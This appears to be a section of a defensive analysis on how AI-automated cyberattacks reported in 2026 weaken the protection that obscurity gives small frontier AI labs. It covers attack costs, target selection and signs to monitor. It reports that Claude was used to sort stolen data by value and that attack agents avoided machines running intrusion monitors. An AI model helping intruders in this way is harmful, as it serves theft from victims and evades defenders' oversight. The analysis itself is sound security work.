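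On 24 November, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that the AI agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and are cheap to run at scale. But they exploit familiar weaknesses, generate a lot of conspicuous network activity and have no capabilities beyond a typical attacker's. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

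In a warning issued on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI described a shift toward "largely automated" attacks and campaigns against organisations worldwide since at least October. It did not identify the attackers or count the incidents. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

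Criminals and states have both used these tools, so a general rise in attacks doesn't show that states are choosing more targets. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, and The Hacker News describe several campaigns whose purposes are clearer:

| Campaign | Attackers | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance, 2026 | Criminals seeking money | Financial institutions | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal data |
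| Theft of AI access keys, 2026 | Several China-linked groups, which Amazon treats as cybercriminals | Holders of keys to AI models | Stolen keys paid for the AI that hunted for more keys |
| ConnectWise supply chain, 2026 | Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state | Attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts | Access to customers' systems through ConnectWise's software |
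| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | China-linked espionage group | More than 200 organisations | Confirmed activity after a break-in at nine |

Theft of access keys matters to any developer that sells access to its models, but a lab with no product has no customers whose keys a criminal could steal. The two espionage campaigns are more informative about state attackers.

Vapor Panda attacked organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), a summary of findings by the security company CrowdStrike, lists foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and think tanks among the targets. The group also targeted 19 US organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors.

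The group's earlier targets had mostly been governments, think tanks and the energy sector, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), so its range seems to have widened. But KIberblick also reports that the group probably used ARTEX to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission. The NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A foreign ministry is not obscure, and the published descriptions don't include how well known most of the companies were.

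It is also unclear how many of the 200 attacks worked. The headline of Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the number of compromised targets at 140, but CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside only nine, which is the safer minimum.

### How much cheaper an attack has become

Public figures on the cost of automated attacks are rare, and the best come from the Vapor Panda campaign. CrowdStrike found that its AI agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times the speed of a human operator, as reported in bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). Speed is only a rough guide to cost, because an agent may try many commands that a skilled person would skip.

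*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents in one intrusion used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. Those tokens would cost $140 to $700 at an assumed price of 10 to 50 cents per million, which is less than RAND's $1,000 ceiling for an amateur's operation. The calculation leaves out the agents' other work, the servers and the human operator, but it suggests that computing costs would not stop a state from adding targets.

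The evidence that a low profile reduces attacks is strongest for spear phishing, but none of these figures measures the effort of writing the messages or working out whom to send them to. For ARTEX, the FBI lists software flaws, weak or leaked passwords and suppliers' access as ways in, but not phishing. Language models have almost certainly made it easier to write a convincing personal message, but these figures don't show how much easier.

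### Why falling costs hurt obscure labs

Cheaper attacks let a state work further down its list of known targets. A simple formula shows how far:

new number of operations = old number ÷ (1 − share of human work that AI takes over)

RAND's figure for a top cyber power is 100 standard operations a year. If AI took over 80% of the human work in each operation, the same staff could run 500 a year, and at 90% they could run 1,000. Either total would be enough to include the company Ladish describes at number 400 on the list.

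But hacking is only part of an operation. Suppose it accounts for half of the human work, and the rest goes into choosing targets, checking results, staying hidden and using what the attackers steal. If AI did 90% of the hacking and none of the rest, it would do 45% of the total work, and the same people could run about 182 operations instead of 100. Target number 400 would still be safe. For the attackers to reach it, AI would have to do 75% of the total work, so the argument depends on how much of the work outside hacking AI can also do.

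Faster search is a separate threat because it helps a state find labs that aren't on its list. Suppose 1,000 companies might be training frontier models. An analyst who spent two days on each would need about nine years to check them all. If AI agents compiled the profiles and the analyst spent 15 minutes checking each one, the job would take about six weeks. In the earlier n × c × s example, raising the small lab's chance of being noticed from 30% to 60% a year would increase its first-year risk from 0.135 to 0.27, above the prominent lab's 0.18.

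A state could also break into a network first and then use AI to identify what it contained. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, Claude searched stolen data for proprietary information and sorted it by value. Agents that could do this reliably could inspect every network in a case like SolarWinds, where human operators followed up on only about 200 of 18,000. A lab that looked unremarkable from outside would lose that protection once the agents found a directory of model weights.

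The ConnectWise campaign is a partial example, since AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud accounts. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. At that speed, attackers have little reason to skip obscure customers.

Automated search also threatens labs that have survived with poor security because nobody looked for weaknesses. The NCSC warned that agents can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

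### What may still need people

Stealing frontier weights is harder than most of the attacks in these reports, because attackers may need to get past good defences, find the right system and copy very large files without setting off an alarm. The current tools are badly suited to that because they are so easy to detect. Trent notes that Vapor Panda's agents avoided computers with software that monitors for intruders, and the FBI reports that such software blocked some attempts to move deeper into networks.

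A lab with solid defences might therefore still force a state to use patient, skilled people, and the state would have to decide whether the lab was worth their time. Low visibility could influence that decision. It would give much less protection to a lab that ignored basic security, because AI agents could steal from it with little human effort.

Recruiting insiders also remains slow. An AI agent could find an engineer's name and write the first message, but someone would still have to spend months winning the engineer's trust, as Xu Yanjun tried to do with one at GE.

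It is unclear how long the shortage of skilled hackers will last. In May 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, linked the growing risk to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", according to The Record. By November, the FBI had warned that ARTEX let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. The NCSC also cautioned that future tools may be designed to avoid detection.

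AI helps defenders too, and a small lab may gain more from it than a large one because it has fewer security staff. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Witts (2026) reports that the British government has used frontier models to find flaws that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to discover. A small frontier developer could use its own capable model to run similar tests on its network every night. The FBI recommends automated testing of this kind, along with systems that automatically revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected computers.

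However, a lab with two security engineers could find more flaws than they have time to fix. David Chismon, another senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find old weaknesses, so a small lab benefits only if it fixes them first.

### How to tell whether the protection is fading

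The most direct sign that low visibility protects less than it did would be a growing share of little-known firms among state attackers' victims. Proofpoint's discovery of previously unseen targets in Taiwan in 2025 might be an early example, but states were already choosing targets broadly before the current tools existed. NCSC (2024) had already judged that data theft by China-linked groups threatened every sector of British society, "not just traditional intelligence targets".

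Victim counts could also mislead. Noisy attacks are easier to detect, so more small firms may report break-ins even if states target them no more often than before. If the tools become stealthier, small firms could disappear from the counts even as attacks on them increase.

Attackers' own target lists would be better evidence, because they include firms that never noticed they were targeted. Such lists occasionally leak. Bot Mutiny reports that the server controlling Vapor Panda's agents intermittently exposed its target files. Researchers could classify the organisations in files like these by size and press coverage, then compare campaigns with similar aims over several years. If little-known firms rose from 20 of 200 targets in one list to 40 of 200 in the next, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

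Another sign would be AI agents choosing the targets. The Hacker News reports that people still chose them in the campaigns documented so far. An operator who told agents to find every company training a large model and break into whichever ones they could would not need to have heard of any of those companies.

The timing of attacks could also show how attackers find their targets. Li Xiaoyu's recorded searches of vaccine developers' networks came after the developers' work was public. If state attackers began probing AI labs that had announced nothing and whose work no journalist had reported, that would be strong evidence that the attackers had found another way to identify targets.
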